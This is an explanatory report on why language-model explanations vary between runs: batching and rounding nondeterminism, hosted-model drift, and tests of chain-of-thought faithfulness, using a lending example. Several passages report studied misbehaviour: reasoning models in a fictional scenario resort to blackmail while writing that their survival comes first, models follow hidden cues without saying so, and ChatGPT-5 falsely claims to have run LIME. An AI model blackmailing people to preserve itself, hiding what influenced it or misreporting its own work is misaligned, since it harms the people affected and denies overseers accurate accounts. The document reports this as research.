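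Some of this disagreement arose because the circuits differed in size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers were responsible, they disagreed 27% of the time. In the full comparison, using the same seed, which selected the prompts, lowered disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%. Evaluating the circuits in the same way, the most influential setting, lowered it to 59.4%. The study covers a single model and task, and it tests the choice of settings rather than run-to-run reproducibility.

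## How hardware and serving change results when nothing else does

A language model's output can change even when the user has fixed everything they can, whereas researchers control the choice of SHAP's background records and the seed used to train an autoencoder. Under greedy decoding (temperature zero), the model always picks the most probable next token and makes no random draws. The same prompt should therefore always produce the same text, yet most hosted models still vary. A lender that asks such a model to explain a refusal may get different reasons on a rerun, even at temperature zero.

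### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0,\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

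In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to register next to $10^{20}$, so rounding removes it.

Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depends on the order of addition. Bfloat16 can't store any number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

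A language model does a vast number of these additions for every token. The GPU routines that perform them, called kernels, can divide a long sum among the chip's cores and then combine the partial sums. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the unpredictable order in which these parallel cores finish is not the main cause of varying results. It is disputing a common explanation, which it quotes from Yuan and colleagues. Some kernels do add partial sums in whatever order the cores finish, but a language model normally uses none of these when it generates text. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical every time.

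The result did change with the size of the job. Multiplying a single row of numbers by a matrix gave a different answer from multiplying the same row together with 2,047 others. A server usually processes several users' requests together, in a batch, to make better use of the GPU, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. If the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. If it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split each sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition. The server may return identical results for identical batches, but each user sees only their own request, so the variation looks random to them.

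A kernel that avoids this problem is called *batch-invariant*. *CoRun* (2026) defines this as giving a request the same output regardless of the other requests in the batch or its position among them. Most kernels already meet a weaker condition, which is to give identical output on repeated runs at one batch size.

Outputs can also vary when batch size stays the same. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a single prompt through the model Qwen3-8B with no other requests in the batch. With the default attention kernel on an H100 GPU, four runs of the same configuration produced two different texts. After they disabled that kernel, repeated runs matched exactly. They did not establish what varied inside the kernel, so the parallel-cores account could be right in this case.

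### From a rounding error to a different text

Most rounding errors have no visible effect. To choose a token, the model gives each candidate a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. With two candidates, the first has the probability

$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the logits. If the two are tied, raising $z_1$ by 0.125 moves $p_1$ from 0.50 to 0.53. If $p_1$ is already 0.99, the same change moves it only to 0.991.

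Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, confirmed this pattern with four models on four kinds of processor, running each configuration 50 times. The logits varied by similar amounts at every level of probability, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9.

Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, so the text changes only when rounding reverses the top two. In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, this happened at the 280th step, when a logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest change that bfloat16 can represent at that size. Yuan and colleagues found a similar case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run and trailed it by 46.64% to 46.65% in another.

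After one token changes, the model is continuing a different text, so later tokens can change too. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the model gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 texts continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, but the texts went on to differ in other ways. When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

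### How often the answers change

A long text gives the model more chances to reach a near-tie, so hardware and serving changes are especially likely to alter the output of models that reason at length before answering. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations, and its response length had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The set is so small that one problem is worth 3.3 points, and on a set of 500 problems the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was only 1.04 points. In FP32, the two standard deviations for accuracy fell to zero and 0.12 points. Higher precision makes reversals much rarer, but the order of addition can still change,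 so identical results are not guaranteed.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, isolated the effect of other users' traffic. They sent 1,319 school mathematics problems to the same server under three loads: eight requests at a time, 64 at a time and all at once.

| Model | Problems on which the text changed | Problems on which the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
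| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

The Qwen model's written solution changed on at least 757 problems where its answer stayed the same. Many of these changes may be trivial, because the count includes any difference in wording. Still, a lender that checks only whether the model repeats its decision would miss most of the variation in what the model writes.

Even a low rate of changed answers matters in some uses. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 requests that required calling a software tool, and two of the calls changed with the shape of the batch. If the tool approved or refused loans, such changes could reverse decisions as well as alter the reasons for them.

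### Attributions from hosted models

Rounding affects numerical explanations as well as written ones. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured this with a method that uses no random sampling. They gave language models a passage and a true-or-false question about it, then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time. The attribution of sentence $i$ is the change in the model's log-odds for "true":

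$$\Delta\ell_i=\ell(x)-\ell(x\setminus i),\qquad \ell=\log P(\text{true})-\log P(\text{false})$$

Here $x$ is the full prompt and $x\setminus i$ is the prompt without the sentence. The researchers repeated the procedure five times, with 3,270 prompts and 27,516 removals each time. They also compared the repeats with a run from about two months earlier. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

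| Model | Log-odds, between repeats | Attributions, between repeats | Ranking of attributions, between repeats | Attributions, against the earlier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, run locally | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, hosted | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| GPT-4o | 0.992 | 0.953 | 0.869 | 0.891 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.996 | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.935 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 |

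The local models gave identical results when rerun, so the method itself added no noise. For the two GPT models, the attributions were less repeatable than the log-odds used to calculate them, because an attribution is the difference between two noisy outputs and is often small compared with either. The rankings agreed least because many attributions were close to zero and easily swapped places, though these swaps matter little for a list of the main reasons. The results do not show how much of the noise came from batching, since a hosted service may also send successive requests to different GPUs.

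Gemini's attributions were identical in all five repeats, which alone would have suggested that its explanations never vary, but their correlation with those from two months earlier was only 0.925. Chlenski and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in the hosted model. Such a change is more like retraining than a rerun, so the new attributions may be as faithful as the old ones.

Users often cannot tell that a hosted model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by sending the single letter "x" to 189 hosted endpoints every hour for more than four months. They compared the average log-probabilities of the first output token from one day to the next and flagged only large, sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public,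 so knowing a model's name and having its weights did not guarantee that the service would behave the same way. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Two of the providers the researchers contacted replied that they could not share details, and one added that it made changes regularly.

An auditor who returns after a year may therefore be unable to reproduce a lender's explanation, even if the lender kept the prompt. Newer services can make checking even harder by not providing log-probabilities, which is why Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families.

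### Explanations that use gradients

Some attribution methods work backwards through the network to calculate how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, and many circuit searches also work backwards. For these methods, the parallel-cores account of why results change may be correct. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used attention routine, commonly adds partial sums in whatever order the cores finish. An explanation that relies on this backward pass could change between runs even if the batch stayed the same.

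This variation is also avoidable. One common version of the routine fixes the order by repeating some of the calculation, which takes 40% more arithmetic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a training system that had to reproduce its backward passes exactly. Its developers switched to an older version of FlashAttention and turned on several deterministic settings, after which two training runs gave identical curves. These results concern training rather than explanations, but gradient attributions use the same kind of backward pass.

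### What a fixed order costs

A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. For example, when combining information from 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might divide them into four groups of 250 to occupy four cores, and into a different number of groups at another time. A batch-invariant kernel can always use groups of 256, with 232 left over at the end.

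Using a fixed order slows the server, because that order is not always the fastest. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests in the ordinary way and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the ordinary server took. Later the same month, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for a deterministic mode in SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. In LMSYS's hardest test, 50 trials produced 18 different outputs in ordinary mode and only one in deterministic mode. SGLang can also repeat deliberate random sampling, because it derives the random numbers from a seed attached to each request.

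A server that handles many kinds of request may slow down more than these averages suggest. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed a reproducible answer, but all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56%. *LLM-42* instead proposes generating text with the fast kernels, checking it against a run that adds numbers in a fixed order, and redoing any part that does not match.

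By late 2026, making serving deterministic slowed it down much less than before. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant individually, and that results vary because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine which kernel is used. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving. The deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long in the same tests, although the worst figures came from overloaded servers. Qi and colleagues keep the ordinary kernels and fix the shape of the batch instead. One version of their method took less than 1% longer than standard batching in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library.

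A company that serves millions of people would notice a slowdown of 4% to 17%, but it is negligible for a lender that processes a few thousand applications a day.

### Why faithfulness does not suffer

Fixing the order of addition does not make an explanation less faithful, because every order approximates the same exact sum and none is more truly the model's computation than another. The weights, the input and the question the explanation answers stay the same, whereas DLIME gains stability by changing the evidence behind the explanation. The model does not get worse at its task either. With Detent, the Qwen model's accuracy on the mathematics problems was 93.5% to 94.2%, compared with 93.7% to 94.0% for ordinary serving.

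This argument assumes that the lender computes the decision and the explanation in the same way. If the lender uses an ordinary server to refuse the applicant and a deterministic one to explain the refusal, the explanation describes a slightly different calculation. Xin and colleagues measured a similar mismatch in reinforcement learning, where a training program recomputes the probabilities of text that a server has already generated. With an ordinary server, between 1% and 48% of the recomputed probabilities exactly matched the originals. When both programs used Detent's kernels and settings, all of them did. Explanation software that recomputes a decision outside the original server could benefit in the same way, so in this case greater reproducibility may slightly improve faithfulness.

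### What identical output leaves open

Two systems can each be reproducible and still give different answers. On the Qwen model, Detent and SGLang's deterministic mode each produced the same text whether they handled 64 requests at a time or all the problems at once. But Detent got seven more problems right than SGLang, so their answers differed on at least seven. Detent also got nine fewer problems right with its setting for light traffic than with its setting for heavier traffic.

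A deterministic setting therefore resembles a random seed, and a lender should likewise commit to one before seeing any results. A fixed order also hides near-ties. A deterministic server would give Feynman's birthplace in the same words every time, so its users would not learn that the model nearly produced different ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run could show how easily rounding could change a text. A lender could easily store those probabilities with the explanation.

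Identical output gives an auditor useful evidence of where a text came from. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* accepted replays of prose that only resembled the original, but a batch-invariant server can reproduce the text exactly. To check for an exact match, the auditor needs the same model weights, software, type and number of GPUs, and settings, because Detent's guarantee covers only one deployment. A match shows that this system produces the text from this prompt, but not that the stated reasons are true.

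## Whether a language model's changing reasons track its computation

When software samples a language model's words, the stated reasons can change from run to run, and it isn't obvious what the changes mean. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) gives an example from a game of Twenty Questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash. After the same conversation, the answer to one question was sometimes yes, with the reason that the object was compact enough to carry, and sometimes no, with the reason that it was typically too large. Because these reasons justify different answers, a comparison of them has to start by identifying which run each one explains.

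### Which run the reasons belong to

Suppose a lender's language model answers immediately and, for one application, gives "refuse" a probability of 80% and "approve" 20%. Every run computes the same probabilities, apart from small differences caused by batching, and the software then draws an answer at random. An explanation could describe why the model favours refusal. But if the software draws "approve", nothing in the model explains why this run differed from the four in five that refuse. A rationale that lists the applicant's strengths omits the random draw that produced the approval.

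Many models instead write a chain of thought, reasoning that comes before the answer. Each sentence they sample becomes part of the input for the next, so an early random choice can change all the reasoning that follows. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that understanding such a model requires studying the many chains of thought it could produce, rather than a single one. An applicant, however, is interested only in the one that led to this refusal. Running the model again makes a second decision, whereas running SHAP again explains the same decision. If the first run refuses because of income and the second because of savings, both explanations may be accurate.

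If the lender asks for reasons only after the model has answered, the model writes a new text to explain its earlier answer. The lender can repeat the request 50 times for the same decision, so all the variation comes from how the explanations are generated, as it does with SHAP. The 50 explanations may still be compatible if each gives only some of the reasons. But if income is the deciding factor in one explanation and irrelevant in another, at least one of them is false.

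Asking a language model to explain its decision can change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave language models choices between risky options. Most of the conversational models chose more like a rational economic agent when they also had to explain their choice in a sentence. More than half of the reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, were largely unaffected. For the affected models, the explanation may describe a choice that the model would not have made if it had not been asked to explain.

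Even when a model reasons before answering, its answer may not depend on the reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made a model that forecasts world events answer without reasoning first. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the same answer that it most often reached after reasoning, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the model would have given the same answer anyway, its reasoning may still be accurate, but it resembles a justification written afterwards.

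Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, compared the two orders directly. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, such as "joyous" before "horses", and measured how far the model's answer probabilities moved from $P$ to $Q$:

$$\mathrm{TVD}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

They then correlated the size of this shift with whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. A faithful explanation should mention the words that shifted the answer and leave out the rest, which would give a high correlation. If the test checked only for the influential words, an explanation that copied out the whole question would pass. The table gives the correlations for the largest model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

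| Task | Reasons after the answer | Reasons before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 0.411 | 0.304 |
| Answer a commonsense question | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Spot the sentence that defies common sense | 0.172 | 0.238 |

Neither order was consistently more faithful, and all the correlations were modest. The model is old, so the comparison between the orders is more useful than the values themselves.

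A lender should still keep the original chain of thought, because text generated later, even by rerunning the model, could not have influenced the decision. But the stored copy shows only what the model wrote before it answered. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 stored traces from counting tasks that models had got wrong. In 434 of them, the answer did not follow from the written reasoning, for example because the reasoning contradicted it or contained no arithmetic.

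*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on reasoning swapped between unrelated maths problems. These models still solved 82% of problems like those in their training, without ever writing a valid derivation. According to the paper, an invalid text does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model. An auditor who reads the stored text would not see any such reasoning.

### Several routes or improvisation

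A model that gives different reasons for the same answer may have several ways of reaching it, like the earlier diagnostic model, for which either abnormal test was enough. Or it may be generating plausible reasons that played no part in producing the answer.

A third possibility is that the question is ambiguous. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked models what probability certain words convey. Several recent models, including GPT-5.4, gave almost the same number every time for nearly every word. But their numbers for "possible" varied much more when they also had to explain their answers. People are split over that word too. The paper suggests that explaining may lead a model to use different readings of the word in different trials, but it did not test this.

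An experiment could test whether a model's varying reasons reflect different routes to its answer or are improvised. Suppose the lender stores one refusal, asks the model 100 times for the main reason and sorts the replies. It then replaces each named input with a harmless value, one at a time, and reruns the decision 100 times for each change. As a check, it does the same with an input that no reply names, such as the postcode. The table shows two possible results.

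| Input changed | Rationales that name it | Refusals if the routes are real | Refusals if the model improvises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 80 | 80 |
| Low income | 50 | 45 | 78 |
| Low savings | 30 | 58 | 82 |
| Short credit file | 20 | 66 | 79 |
| Postcode | 0 | 81 | 40 |

If the model's reasons vary because it reaches the decision in different ways, the inputs it names affect the decision, and those it names most often affect it most. If it makes up its reasons, it names inputs that hardly matter and leaves out one that does. If the lender runs the model 100 times for each change to the inputs, differences of up to about 11 refusals could be due to chance. The lender would also have to change inputs in pairs. When two inputs are each enough for a refusal, changing only one leaves the refusal in place, so the model's reasons would wrongly look made up.

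Sarfati and colleagues ran the nearest existing test. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts of a smaller forecasting model, making 1,303 removals across 354 questions, and ran each prompt three times. They also measured how much the reasoning differed between runs of the same prompt, to separate the effect of a missing article from ordinary variation. The stated probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would have on a rerun. With only three runs per prompt, some of the shifts in probability may have been chance, but the result suggests that the reasons can stay the same when the basis for the forecast has changed.

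The same model was much more likely to mention using an article that Sarfati and colleagues had made up to mislead it. It adopted and cited the false evidence on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

Changing the inputs shows how a model decides in general, but not which route it took in one run. To test that, Macar and colleagues cut a recorded chain of thought just before a chosen sentence and sampled the rest again, 100 times per sentence. Models often return to an idea after losing the sentence that first expressed it, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed away. They then compared the outcomes:

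$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'\mid S\text{ never returns})\ \|\ p(A)\,\bigr]$$

Here $A$ is the outcome with sentence $S$ in place, $A'$ is the outcome without the idea $S$ expresses, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when $A$ and $A'$ have the same distribution.

They applied this to a fictional scenario in which four reasoning models sometimes resort to blackmail. The models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to state a motive, but these scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. If two outcomes were equally likely, such a score would correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points in their probabilities. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The stated motive was apparently closer to a rationalisation than a cause.

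Macar and colleagues found more evidence that a model's changing reasons can reflect real differences in how it reaches a decision. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, screen job applicants, and chose eight prompts on which its decision varied. They sampled 500 chains of thought for each and grouped similar sentences. The model gave different reasons in different runs, and those reasons affected its decision. For example, sentences that called the candidate overqualified made a rejection more likely. Sentences of the same kind had similar effects across runs.

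The candidate's name also affected how often some of these reasons came up, although the reasoning almost never mentions race or gender as a factor. A chain of thought could therefore accurately describe what led to one rejection without explaining why that reason was more likely for some candidates than for others. An investigator would need to see how the reasons vary across many runs to find this pattern, and a single repeatable explanation would not show it.

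Other influences on the wording are too slight to count as reasons. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, removed single words from chains of thought and checked whether the most probable next word changed. In one case, the most probable next word was "complete" at 14.4%, followed by "significant" at 12.1%. Removing an earlier "and" lowered the probability of "complete" to 8.5% and made "significant" the most probable. When asked, the model predicted that removing the "and" would change nothing.

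Four open models denied the influence of 10.7% to 79.7% of such words, depending on the model and the task. Human annotators judged 87% of a sample of the denied words unnecessary to the reasoning. The denials were therefore reasonable about which words should matter, but wrong about what the model would do.

### From hidden cues to predicted behaviour

Doubts about stated reasons go back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. They added cues that pushed models such as GPT-3.5 towards particular answers, and the models followed the cues but gave reasons that did not mention them. Chua and Evans (2025) ran a similar test on early reasoning models in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*. They looked only at questions where a cue had changed the model's answer, and used another model to judge whether the reasoning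 described the cue as an influence.

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |

The reasoning models' explanations mentioned more of the influences, but still left out most of them other than the professor's opinion. When models changed their answers because a user asked "Are you sure?", almost none gave the question as the reason. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced them.

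A hint can influence a model's answer through its written reasoning even when that reasoning never mentions the hint. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that didn't mention it, and pasted it into a prompt without the hint. The more of the reasoning they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The reasoning therefore helped cause the answer, but it was incomplete as an explanation because it omitted the hint.

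Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that cue tests become less informative as models improve, because better models stop falling for the cues. They tested instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model judged one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

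$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Self-explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about the particular model, not just sensible remarks about the task.

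But between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, its answer was to swerve.

### What nondeterminism does to the tests

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing faithfulness tests do not suit language models, partly because both the answers and the explanations can change between runs. They want researchers to stop treating the output of a single run as definitive evidence. Their position paper reports no new experiments, but arithmetic supports the point. Suppose the lender's model refuses an application 80% of the time and the lender changes an input that has no effect. One run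 before the change and one run after will give different decisions 32% of the time. A test that compares single runs would count each difference as proof that the input mattered.

The problem is less severe where answers are stable. Chua and Evans found that chance and slight changes in the prompt switched 1% to 5% of answers, while their cues switched around 10% to 30%, so most of the switches they counted were probably due to the cues. Mayne and colleagues took one output per case. If a model would have judged the second case differently on another run, even an accurate explanation could lead to a wrong prediction, so some of the explanations they classed as highly misleading may have been classed that way by chance. Repeated runs would show how many. Testing is still possible despite Herrewijnen and colleagues' objection, but it requires more runs and comparisons of rates.

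In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models for edits instead of reasons. Each model classified a text, made the smallest edit it expected to reverse its classification, and then classified the edited version. Across ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also found that larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but they found no clear trend among proprietary models.

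A model can pass this test with little self-knowledge. Replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" in a film review will probably reverse the rating of any competent model, including the one that made the edit. Asking the model to name the key evidence before editing made its explanations look better but describe the model less accurately. Its edits became smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked as important, but they reversed the classification less often.

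### Sampling more paths and changing the prompt

If single rationales are unreliable, a lender might hope that sampling many would help. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 100 school maths problems, sampled 1, 5 or 20 chains of thought per problem and took the most common answer. Mehta counted a chain of thought as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave without reasoning.

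| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 paths | Faithfulness with 1, 5 and 20 paths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |

Mehta attributes Claude's jump to overthinking, but a fault in collecting or reading the answers is a more plausible cause. The design makes overthinking unlikely because the software sampled and scored each path separately, so the number of paths could not have affected any one of them. The average score should be about the same for 1, 5 and 20 paths, and with 100 problems chance would account for a difference of perhaps ten points, not 62. An accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible on exactly 100 problems.

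The measure has a weakness, since it marks reasoning as unfaithful whenever the model could have got the same answer without it. But a person who can do a sum in their head may still write the steps down correctly. The study therefore gives little reason to think that sampling more paths makes any one of them more or less faithful, though it does give a better picture of how the reasons vary.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* Three models decided whether pairs of records described the same thing, such as a camera on two shopping sites, and scored each field's importance to the decision. At temperature zero, the averages for each method varied by less than 5% over five repeats. But the rankings of the fields agreed poorly between a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one with ten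 worked examples. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), Llama 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often scored between 0 and 0.5, and ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6.

These comparisons do not strictly measure reproducibility, because each prompt was a new input and produced its own decision. But the records and the task had not changed, and the format of a request is a poor reason for a different explanation. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found something similar in models' reports about their own states, such as "I'm uncertain". These reports shifted with the framing of the prompt while the model's functional state stayed the same.

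Teofili and colleagues also tested faithfulness by deleting the highest-scored features and measuring how fast performance fell. Methods that perturb the input from outside, including one based on LIME, identified the important features significantly better than the models' own scores did.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the models how they had arrived at their scores. Claude described a rule of thumb similar to LIME but said it had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formulas, though in several replies it acknowledged that the numbers were placeholders. Llama described different methods for different records. None of the models had run such an algorithm.

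Agreement between the varying explanations did not prove that a feature mattered, but it was still a good guide to which features to test. Teofili and colleagues collected the features that came up most often across the three prompts and tested only those with the outside methods. This produced results nearly as faithful as those of a full search, using far fewer tokens.

### Training models to give matching reasons

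Developers could also train a model to explain itself better, but the usual kind of training may make its explanations worse. When Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to rate responses as a reward model would during training, it preferred those that concealed the cue to those that admitted it. They offer this as indirect evidence that learning from such ratings made older models less open than reasoning models.

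Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained two small Llama models to make their explanations more consistent with their answers. They sampled five explanations for each answer to a multiple-choice question. They used LIME to estimate how much each word of the question influenced the answer and each explanation, then correlated the answer's ranking of words with each explanation's. They then trained the model to prefer the explanation with the highest correlation over the one with the lowest. The table gives the correlations for the larger model on commonsense questions.

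| Explanation, out of five | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.050 | 0.079 |
| Average | 0.182 | 0.206 |
| Best | 0.313 | 0.335 |

The explanations matched the answers slightly better, and accuracy barely changed. But the gap between the best and worst explanation narrowed only from 0.263 to 0.256, so by this measure the five explanations were about as uneven as before. The training had to contrast good explanations with bad ones. When Admoni and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the best ones, the average correlation fell by about 41%.

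These figures also come from a model whose decisions had been changed by the training. A lender might prefer to leave its decision model alone and use the trained model only to write explanations. In that arrangement the average correlation was 0.202, which is still an improvement, but the explanations then come from a different model than the decisions.

It is doubtful that any of this made the explanations more faithful. The correlation measures how closely the words that influenced the answer match the words that influenced the explanation, not whether the explanation is true. An explanation could depend heavily on the word "income" and still state that income was irrelevant. The gains also mostly disappeared when Admoni and colleagues switched to a different attribution method. They argue that the training did not simply exploit quirks of LIME, because scores on a second comparison of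 the attributions also improved. But that comparison used the same kind of attributions, so it would share their errors.

Admoni and colleagues also had LIME and a gradient-based method rank the same sets of five explanations. The two methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would match as well on average, though the researchers call this moderate agreement. The training made the explanations agree better with one attribution method's account of the answer, but that is weak evidence of faithfulness if a second method is no more likely than chance to pick the same best explanation.

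## Whether stability has to cost faithfulness

Batch-invariant computation makes outputs repeatable without making explanations less faithful, but three other findings suggest that stability does reduce faithfulness. One concerns stability when LIME is rerun, another when the input changes slightly, and the third when the model is retrained.

For reruns, a standard formula shows when a trade-off arises. Let $e^*$ be the exact explanation, $\hat e$ the explanation from one run, and $\bar e$ the average over all possible runs. Then

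$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat e-e^*\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat e-\bar e\|^2+\|\bar e-e^*\|^2$$

The left-hand side is the expected squared error of one run. The first term on the right is the variation between runs, and the second is the systematic error, which rerunning the method does not change. Drawing more samples reduces the variation, usually without adding systematic error, so explanations become both more reproducible and more accurate. If a lender picks a seed at random and fixes it, the runs agree but the expected error does not change. A trade-off arises when a remedy reduces the variation by adding systematic error.

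### Widening LIME's neighbourhood

Visani and colleagues found such a trade-off in the kernel that LIME uses to weight its sampled points when it fits a linear function. For a point $x$ and the input $x_{\text{ref}}$, the weight is

$$w(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{k}\right)$$

The kernel width $k$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A point at distance 1 has a weight of 0.14 if $k$ is 0.5 and 0.82 if $k$ is 5.

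Visani and colleagues showed the effect of the width using the curve $y=x\sin x+10$ for $x$ between 0 and 10, which peaks near 2, dips near 5 and peaks again near 8. They kept 20 points from the curve, fitted a fifth-degree polynomial to them and treated the polynomial as the model to explain. The polynomial is almost straight over a short stretch, so a line fits it well there, but no line fits it well over a stretch that includes both peaks.

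They ran LIME at many kernel widths and recorded two scores between 0 and 1. $R^2$ measures how well the line fits the model, and the *coefficients stability index* is high when repeated runs give statistically equal coefficients. The repeated runs used the same model and input, so the index measures reproducibility. As the kernel widened, $R^2$ fell and the index rose, wherever on the curve they placed the input.

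Visani and colleagues say that $R^2$ falls because a straight line approximates a smooth curve less well further from the point where they touch. They say the index rises because regression estimates a slope more precisely when the points are more widely spread.

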